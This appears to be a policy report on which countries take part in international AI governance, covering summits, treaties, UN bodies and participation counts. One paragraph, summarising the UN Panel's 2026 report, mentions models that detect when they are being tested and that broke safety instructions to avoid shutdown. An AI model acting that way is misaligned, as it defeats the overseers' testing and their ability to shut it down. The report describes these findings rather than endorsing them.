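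Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia signed a text in this series for the first time. Nigeria, which had signed all three earlier texts, and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list. The number of African signatories rose from seven to twelve even though these two countries, among the continent's largest economies, dropped out.

The declaration does not use the word "safety", and the closest of its seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI". In that section, the signatories recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and suitable policy frameworks. They also welcome a shared online collection of testing tools and good practice, which is voluntary to use. The other six themes are access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems. Fortune judged the week strong on investment but weak on binding commitments.

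CSIS reported soon after the Seoul summit that French officials already planned to make safety only one of five topics in Paris. The host had therefore chosen the broader agenda before anyone signed the Paris text. That timing doesn't fit well with the view that safety faded because poorer countries arrived with other priorities, although many governments do care more about access, as Schwab and colleagues observed. A declaration with weaker demands is also easier to sign, which probably helps explain why Washington and Beijing could both accept the Indian text.

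Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and wants to stress participation by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the plans. The Swiss Government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

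### A treaty with a narrower door

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. Countries that join the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rules apply directly to public authorities, but each country has some choice about how to deal with private companies. The convention does not single out frontier models, and it excludes activities that protect national security.

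The Council's members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states. Okolo and Raji list the five from Latin America as Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The other six were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. Schwab and colleagues call these six high-income OECD states, but the Holy See is not one. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part.

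The convention opened for signature in September 2024. According to Okolo and Raji's count, which is now more than a year old, it had 16 signatories by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority. The five Latin American states that had helped write the treaty had therefore not yet signed it.

Signing the treaty also doesn't bind a country to it. The country must ratify it, usually with its parliament's approval. The treaty comes into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council's treaty office keeps a running list of ratifications.

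Countries outside the Council that took part in the negotiations gained the right to sign the convention, as well as a chance to change its wording. Only the Council's members, the EU and the eleven non-members that negotiated may sign, which is a narrower rule than Okolo and Raji give when they write that non-members may sign. Any other state has to wait until the treaty is in force. The Council's Committee of Ministers may then invite it to join, but only if every country already bound by the treaty agrees.

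Peru, for example, could have signed on the first day, whereas Ghana needed, and still needs, an invitation that any one party can block. If invited, Ghana will have to accept the text more or less as it stands. Ghana and Cameroon became observers on the Council's AI committee only after the text was final, but they can follow the committee's later work and comment on it.

Okolo and Raji point out that eight non-European countries later joined the Council's 1981 data-protection convention, five of them African: Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia. Joining gave these countries the treaty's protections and a place in its later meetings, though European governments had written the original rules. African states could join the AI convention in the same way. In this report's terms, they would then have participation, and perhaps some representation in how the parties apply the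 treaty, but no influence on its text.

### The G7, the OECD and newer groups

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, started the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and later a framework through which companies report how they follow the code. Countries can't apply to join the G7. Japan set up a Friends Group in 2024 for governments that support the process, and around fifty countries joined at the start. Members endorse the code and can discuss how to use it, but most had no part in writing it.

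The G7's own interest in the Hiroshima Process may be fading. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to Évian as partner countries. It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, an opportunity most of the world's governments did not have.

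The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. They are voluntary and cover safety along with fairness, transparency and other goals. Non-members can adopt them too, and Okolo and Raji name five that have: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are covered as OECD members.

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate club in which governments and experts worked on AI projects. It merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and its members are now the OECD countries and a few others, including India and Senegal. New members must support the OECD principles and get the existing members' agreement. This makes it easier to join than the OECD, but it isn't open to every country. In a much-quoted count based on clubs of this kind, the United Nations found that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading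 AI initiatives.

Governments formed or expanded several more groups in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will probably host in Shanghai. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

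The American groups are not mainly about safety, so membership is poor evidence of a country's role in AI safety governance. These groups also make a signature a less clear sign of inclusion, because a government may sign to stay on good terms with Washington or Beijing. Joining more groups also means sending the same few officials to more meetings. The United Nations' Global Dialogue, by contrast, is open to all 193 member states.

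### Where countries vote on technical standards

The international standards committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes technical documents that companies can follow. One of its best-known standards sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. Standards are voluntary at first, but a regulator can refer to one in a rule, or a government can require its suppliers to follow it. A company may then have to follow a standard that its own country never discussed in order to sell abroad.

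Countries join through their national standards bodies, which choose between two kinds of membership. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment, but don't have the same vote in the committee. Counting both kinds together would therefore exaggerate how many countries help decide what goes into a standard. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size, and both the United States and China are participating members.

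A country's standards body can help write AI standards without an invitation from a summit host or ratification by a parliament, but it needs resources, mainly experts' time. A standard usually takes years of meetings, in which specialists draft clauses and answer one another's comments, and their employers normally pay for the hours. A large AI company can assign an engineer to this work, while a small standards body may have one official who covers AI along with dozens of other subjects. That official can vote at the end, but by then other countries' engineers have usually written the draft.

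## How are countries represented at the United Nations and in scientific reports?

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is made up of experts who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where government delegates speak for their countries and discuss how to govern AI.

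Governments had promised both bodies a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted by consensus. They then created the bodies through resolution 79/325, which they passed without a vote. Neither body can make rules, and the resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both to non-military AI.

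### How the UN chose forty experts

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, such as a university or a company. UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

A government can nominate someone to the Scientific Panel on AI but cannot appoint them. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The UN's telecommunication agency, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but he decided which 40 names to recommend. He announced them on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes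 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly appointed them later that month.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

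The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, she also complained that the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "nontransparent way" and said her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, because members don't need their government's support.

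Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Ukraine's delegate linked to a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list of members at once, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding its support from the other 39.

### Where the members come from, and where they work

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The table sorts the names in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by UN regional group, counting the United States with the Western group.

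| UN regional group | UN member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

The Western group makes up 15% of the UN's member states but holds 38% of the Panel's seats. Even so, the Panel is far more geographically mixed than the testing Network, which has one African member and none from Latin America.

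Many members work abroad, so nationality is only a rough guide to where their experience comes from. Four of the eight African members are professors at universities in North America or Europe: Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Two members work at Princeton, as many as the UN lists under China. At least seven members work mainly for American universities or companies, although the UN lists only two under the United States.

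An emigrant who works in New Jersey is less likely to know how a ministry in Dakar buys software than someone who advises that ministry, though the emigrant may know Senegal very well. Other members work in their home countries. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, and Leslie Teo of Singapore leads work on SEA-LION, an open language model for Southeast Asia.

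### An expert from a country does not speak for it

Members of the Panel serve "in their personal capacity", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Delegates, by contrast, present the position their government has given them, and the government can replace them if they don't.

Suppose Brazil's government disliked a draft finding about deforestation and data centres. Its delegate in the Dialogue would have to object, while Teresa Ludermir, the Brazilian on the Panel, would have to ignore the government's view and judge the evidence. Her seat makes it more likely that someone on the Panel knows Brazilian research, but she does not represent Brazil's government. The Panel's mix of nationalities is therefore a much better guide to whose knowledge it can draw on than to whose interests have an advocate there.

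In practice, the two roles can overlap. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and is a managing director at Sberbank. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Both know what their governments would like without being instructed. Company roles can overlap with membership in the same way, since four members have their main jobs at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, though disclosure doesn't remove the conflicts.

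### What the Panel reported in July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance.

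The members found that companies largely design the tests of their own models and government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The members could not say how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic, or whether existing governance measures work.

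The report discusses unequal capacity at much greater length than the summit texts on safety did. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. One Panel member is Ethiopian, but the members wrote as a group, so outsiders can't tell whether he supplied the Tigrinya example or whether the Panel would have found it without him.

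The Assembly asked for a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The members mostly followed this instruction, though they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. They declare only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

The Panel's balanced membership can't correct imbalances in the research it reviews. The Assembly told the Panel to synthesise existing research, and the Panel's members observe that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies tend to focus on large firms and formal jobs. An expert from Burkina Faso could point out that nobody has studied informal traders in Ouagadougou, but the Panel has no mandate to study them. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

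### The older and narrower scientific report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and gives governments a different role. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the report and provided a secretariat inside its safety institute.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had an Expert Advisory Panel with one representative each from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. About a hundred experts contributed to the report in all. The panel for the 2026 edition was about the same size. Countries got places mainly through their links to the AI summits, so most UN members had no chance to nominate anyone.

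The advisers comment on the work and agreed its procedures with the chair, but they don't approve the text. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the secretariat also collected comments from companies and civil society, and the chair and writers considered all the feedback and used it "where needed". The government describes the content as free of government and industry influence. That is believable for the wording, but Britain picked the chair and housed the staff. It agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

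The table compares the two AI reports with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | May nominate candidates; the Assembly appoints the whole list | About 30 nominate one adviser each | Appoint leadership bodies |
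| Who settles the text | The 40 members | The chair and the writers | Experts write it; governments approve the summary |
| Length of a cycle | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change |

Bengio leads the 2026 safety report and co-chairs the UN group. That group's preliminary report cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. On safety, the UN's more representative body has so far relied partly on work organised by fewer countries.

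### How much say should governments have over the science?

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel when they negotiated the resolution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of developing countries in UN talks on AI, says the bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence and mostly got their way.

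The argument for representing countries in scientific reports is that governments act on findings they regard as legitimate. They are more likely to see a report that way if they helped choose its questions and if its writers understood their circumstances. At the IPCC, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, so they can't easily disown the result. A small state with no AI researchers may also have few other ways to get its problems studied. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". China's representative wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills and equipment, as a core issue.

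Opponents of government approval fear that governments would weaken or block findings they dislike. Approval at the IPCC was already slow, and it has become harder as climate politics has become more bitter. A seven-year assessment of AI that started when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear in 2029. EU members and the countries that joined their statement told the Assembly that the Panel's independence would be essential to its legitimacy, while the developing countries had used legitimacy to argue for the opposite design.

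Regional balance does not require government control. The Secretary-General can pick experts from every region and still leave them free to write what they like, which is roughly what Guterres did. Balancing expertise with local knowledge is harder. If the UN selects for international reputation, it will often pick people who left poor countries for rich universities, but if it insists on people who work in their home countries, it will have a smaller group to choose from, with fewer publications and less computing power. The present membership is a compromise between the two. Mexico's representative praised its "solid balance", while Britain's stressed both rigour and diverse perspectives.

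For AI, speed and freedom from vetoes seem more valuable than government approval of each sentence, especially since governments can express their own views in the Dialogue. Governments could still suggest questions without editing the answers, and the Panel's members have already offered to take on tasks that member states set. Knowing how the members settle disagreements would also help. The Assembly left the Panel's rules of procedure open, and Britain urged the members to agree on rules and publish them.

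### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for a UN dialogue on AI governance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at 163 delegations, or about five-sixths of the UN's membership. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. The larger figures may include people who registered but didn't attend. By either count of countries, attendance at the Dialogue exceeded the number of signatories at any of the four AI summits.

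Guterres opened the meeting by calling for wider access to AI and for any future agreement to put safety first, above all the safety of children. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, and that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too important for only a few to shape. The Panel presented its report. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part alongside governments.

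The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and published a summary in September. Governments did not negotiate it, so it commits nobody to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who can develop and govern AI.
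- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these. The chairs also acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which make up most of what a real agreement would have to settle. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars reviewed the delegations' statements and found very little about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. Delegations repeatedly raised access to the technology, which the scholars thought was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

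### One statement for 134 countries

If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours of the two days. Developing countries deal with the limited time partly by negotiating as the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc that has grown from 77 countries in 1964 to 134 and speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The members agree on a common position, and then one country (Uruguay in 2026) presents it and negotiates for all of them.

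A government with two overworked diplomats in New York gains a lot from negotiating through a bloc that includes more than two-thirds of the UN's members. The bloc provides a negotiator who follows every draft, and the government's wishes have the other members' backing. Without the bloc, many of these countries would have no representation in the detailed talks.

A bloc's size counts for less when the Assembly works by consensus, because a small group of determined opponents can refuse to agree. The bloc did not get the link it wanted between governments and the Panel. But the final resolution reserves a co-chair position for a developing country in both bodies and makes capacity gaps one of the Dialogue's topics. Those clauses suit the bloc, though it may not have had to fight for them.

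The common position also hides differences within the bloc. The three legal scholars found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in its Geneva statement, but Uruguay, which spoke for the bloc, called for AI "grounded in international human rights law" in its own statement. Uruguay's representative also expressed the group's regret that a vote on the Panel had taken place, yet one member of the group, Paraguay, voted against the Panel and another, Tunisia, abstained.

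Joint positions of this kind tend to settle on what no member opposes, which for AI is usually access to technology, money and skills. The bloc includes Singapore, which leads international tests of frontier models, and many states with little or no AI policy. It also speaks jointly with China, which has frontier or near-frontier developers. Its joint statements are therefore unlikely to include hard demands on the companies that build the most capable models, even if some members would like them to.

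Governments do not always speak for their citizens either. Three days before the Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of mostly Southern civil society groups, published their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They demanded an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of the South's cheap labour, minerals, land and water to build AI that others own. They also wanted publicly owned computing power and tougher treatment of corporations. Their statement puts human rights at the centre, while the bloc's does not mention them.

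### The second session and the 2027 review

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must hold talks in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij expects this task to shape the choice of themes and the consultations beforehand, and wants the chairs to use the Panel's findings as a guide.

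Governments negotiate an agreed text, unlike a chairs' summary, so the G77 will be able to press for wording and its opponents to refuse it. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, so governments could reopen the argument about their role in the Panel.

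The scope of the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact is still open. Diplomats appointed by the General Assembly's president will run it. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that they should look beyond the Compact's text to the initiatives that have developed around it, such as the G7's code of conduct and the network of safety institutes. The members of each initiative decide who can join, and other countries have no standing in it. Every country could comment on these initiatives in a broad review, but not in a narrow one. Schoemaker heads digital work at a UN University research centre and so has some stake in a larger UN role. A broad review could also produce little more than comments, since the initiatives don't answer to the General Assembly.

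Schoemaker explains more persuasively why equal seats lead to unequal representation. Some delegations have nobody who can follow a technical negotiation, some ministries can't work out a position to send them, and some governments can't afford to send anyone. The Assembly anticipated the problem of cost in 2025, when it encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries. It made those contributions voluntary and told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources.

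## How is participation counted, and what do the counts show?

In 2024, 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives. This is the most quoted figure on participation in AI governance, and it comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The UN Secretary-General had asked this group of experts how the world should govern AI. The arithmetic is sound, but other reasonable lists of initiatives give figures from zero to 184.

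### The seven initiatives

The Advisory Body chose initiatives from outside the UN that bring together countries from more than one region:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the ministers' declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
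- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

A country counts as taking part if its own government endorsed the text or joined the drafting. Membership of the European Union or the African Union is not enough by itself, so the EU's signature at Bletchley does not count as participation by Latvia.

| Initiatives per country | Countries | Participations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
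| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 211 |

The last column is the product of the first two. If every country had joined everything, the total would be 1,351, so the 211 actual participations are about 16% of the maximum. The mean is just under 1.1 per country, but the typical country has none. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. They make up less than 4% of UN members but account for 23% of the participations.

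Those seven countries are the G7. No other country could have had a full score, because one item on the list is a G7 statement, which only G7 members can issue. Participation is concentrated, but the list exaggerates this a little. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would have a full score and the G7's share would fall to 21%.

Participation varies widely by region. The countries with no participation include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 countries in the Western group have participated. The six African countries that have participated are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

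Europe's near-perfect record owes a lot to the Council of Europe, whose 46 members all had a place in the treaty negotiations. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, counts as a participant, while Bangladesh, with more than 170 million, does not. Some of the initiatives also overlap, since the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's and the hosts in Seoul reused the Bletchley guest list. A country that missed one initiative in either pair probably missed the other for the same reason, so the seven initiatives offered fewer than seven separate chances to take part.

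### What other lists would show

The figure of 118 soon appeared without its qualifications. In *The Global Majority AI Agenda*, Stewart Gloster and Bawa (2024) reprint the Advisory Body's chart and conclude that 118 UN members "have yet to participate in global AI governance". But the General Assembly, where all of those countries have a vote, had adopted two resolutions on AI earlier that year. The Advisory Body says in a note that it left out both resolutions, along with UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

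The next table shows how the number of countries with no participation depends on the list used. The recounts were made for this report and follow the Advisory Body's rule, except in the line on attendance.

| List | Countries taking part in none |
|---|---|
| Membership of the testing Network | 184 |
| Bletchley, Seoul and the Network | 163 |
| The Advisory Body's seven initiatives | 118 |
| The seven and the New Delhi Declaration | About 101 or fewer |
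| The seven and attendance at the 2026 UN Dialogue | About 30 or fewer |
| The seven and the UNESCO Recommendation | 0 |

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation together, and nearly every country is a member. The few that aren't, such as Israel, already have at least one participation from another source. Adding the Recommendation would therefore remove all 118 countries from the bottom row, raise the mean to about 2.1 and cut the G7's share to 14%. The gaps between countries would hardly change, because almost every country would gain one point; Canada, for example, would still be seven points ahead of Nepal.

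The New Delhi figure is a lower bound because it comes from totals, not a full comparison of names. Only 75 countries had taken part in any of the seven initiatives, and at least two of those, Nigeria and South Africa, did not sign in New Delhi. Ninety countries signed, so about 17 or more must have come from the 118 that had taken part in none. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) names several likely ones, including Nepal, Oman and Tanzania. At least eight of the twelve African signatories were newcomers.

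The date of a count matters too. The Advisory Body warned that its analysis would probably be out of date within months. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives 86 signatory countries for New Delhi when the summit closed, four fewer than the foreign ministry's later list. For Paris, HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, four more than the Canadian government's published list.

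Counting attendance instead of signatures raises the numbers again. The Pioneer reports that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit (unrelated to the UN's figure of 118), about 28 more than signed. The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 had 163 delegations, so about 30 UN members were absent.

The rule about regional unions also has a large effect. The African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. If Paris were on the list and the Commission's signature counted for the African Union's members, the number of African countries with no participation would drop from 48 to zero. The Advisory Body's stricter rule seems right for counting participation, but a count of representation would have to give some credit for the Commission's signature.

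The Advisory Body's list omits regional work, which makes up much of what poorer countries do on AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) analyses 327 official documents on AI from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings, ASEAN and APEC. Only the G20 is on the Advisory Body's list. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists other initiatives that could be counted, such as a forum on AI cooperation between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Counting participation in meetings like that one would put different countries at the top.

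A UN body also had some reason to favor a list that made initiatives outside the UN look exclusive, since it went on to recommend a UN panel and a UN dialogue. But it was open about what it had left out of the list, and its point about who gets invited is still valid.

For AI safety, 163 is a better figure than 118. The OECD and G20 principles deal with AI in general, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Network deal mainly with the risks of advanced models. Only 30 countries had signed either the Bletchley or the Seoul text by the end of 2024, including all nine countries in the Network. Adding the New Delhi declaration raises the total, but that declaration contains so little on safety that signing it is weak evidence that a country takes part in safety work.

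### Who can act for a country?

The Advisory Body counted only governments. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which research institutes in Beijing published in February 2025, also counts companies, scientists and private citizens. It scores 40 countries on six pillars, including international participation. For that pillar, the researchers gave each country a tick for each of ten activities it took part in. The country totals below are this report's own tally of those ticks.

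| Activity | Who took part | Countries ticked, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | 23 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Governments | 22 |
| Call to Action on military AI, 2023 | Governments | 11 |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, 2024 | Governments | 8 |
| First meeting of the testing Network, 2024 | Governments | 8 |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Individuals | 29 |
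| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies | 6 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Oxford, 2023 | Mainly scientists | 5 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, 2024 | Mainly scientists | 5 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Venice, 2024 | Mainly scientists | 7 |

Six countries have all five governmental ticks: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fifteen have none.

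The activity ticked for the most countries is signing the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised it. People signed as individuals, so a country could get a tick without its government doing anything. For example, a signature from a professor in Oslo would be enough to give Norway a tick. Ten of the 40 countries, including Norway, Poland, Russia, South Africa and Sweden, have no other tick.

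Counting private activities also changes the countries' ranking. China has two governmental ticks and France has five, but China's companies and scientists bring its total to seven, the same as France's. That total may fairly reflect how involved Chinese researchers are, but it would be a misleading measure of what the Chinese government has agreed to, because it doesn't separate governmental from private activities.

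Two of the five governmental activities come from a series of meetings on military AI, which is separate from the summits that began at Bletchley. A note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), signed in Paris, limits it to civil uses, as at earlier summits. Military AI raises safety problems of its own, but in an index that mixes the two, countries get credit for diplomacy about weapons. Germany and the Netherlands each get two of their four governmental ticks from the military meetings.

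If the military texts are excluded, Australia and Canada join the six leaders, so eight countries have a full score. Kenya would be the ninth, since it signed at Bletchley and Seoul and belonged to the Network at its first meeting, but it is not one of the 40 countries. These nine leaders in government participation are exactly the countries in the Network.

The choice of countries distorts the result for Africa most. South Africa is the only African country in the index, which records no participation by its government. The index omits Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which had all signed both summit texts. A reader who relied on the index alone would conclude that no African government had taken part, and would think the researchers' call for "wider participation" even more urgent than it is.

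The index also has smaller problems. It gives New Zealand no tick for Bletchley, although the country signed the declaration four months before the index came out. It gives Britain no tick for the company commitments made in Seoul, although Google joined them and the index elsewhere treats Google DeepMind as a British company.

### How much is each act worth?

A tick gives the same credit for hosting a summit as for signing its declaration. Schwab and colleagues instead weight different kinds of engagement. They needed evidence that their AI middle powers covered a wide range, so they scored 19 of them (all but the EU) from 0 to 10 on six subjects, including participation in international AI governance. The formula for participation is a simple average:

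P = (G + H + S) / 3

G is 10 if the country belongs to the Global Partnership on AI and 0 if it doesn't. H works the same way for the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process. S is a score out of 10 for the four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi. A country earns points for different kinds of engagement at each summit, and Schwab and colleagues divide its total by the most points available there. They then average the summit scores in a way meant to avoid penalising countries that became involved late.

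Two yes-or-no memberships therefore make up two-thirds of the score. A country with both gets at least 20/3, or 6.67, even if it took no part in any summit, and that is also the most a country with only one can get with a perfect summit record. Summit participation therefore can't lift a country with one membership above a country with both.

Singapore scores 7.70 and Kenya 4.82 because membership points outweigh Kenya's better result at the summits. Working backwards from the formula gives Singapore 20 points from its memberships and 3.1 from the summits, and Kenya 10 from its one membership and about 4.5 from the summits.

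By this report's recount, ranking countries on the summits alone would raise Brazil from thirteenth to fourth and drop Singapore from twelfth to seventeenth. Neither order looks right for AI safety. Singapore has led part of every joint test the Network has published, but this formula doesn't count joint testing.

Some of the summit scores are hard to explain. Peru's works out at about 4.9, higher than Kenya's, although Kenya signed all four declarations and Peru signed neither of the first two. This is probably because of the allowance for latecomers, but South Africa's score of about 1.0 seems inconsistent with that allowance, since it signed only in Paris. Schwab and colleagues report the points for signing or refusing in Paris but not those for other kinds of engagement, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores from their description.

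The formula gives a country 4 points for signing the Paris summit statement and 3 for declining to sign. Schwab and colleagues treat refusal as active engagement because several governments gave reasons for not signing. Under this rule, Britain, which declined to sign, has the highest overall score at 9.29, just ahead of France, the summit's host, at 9.24.

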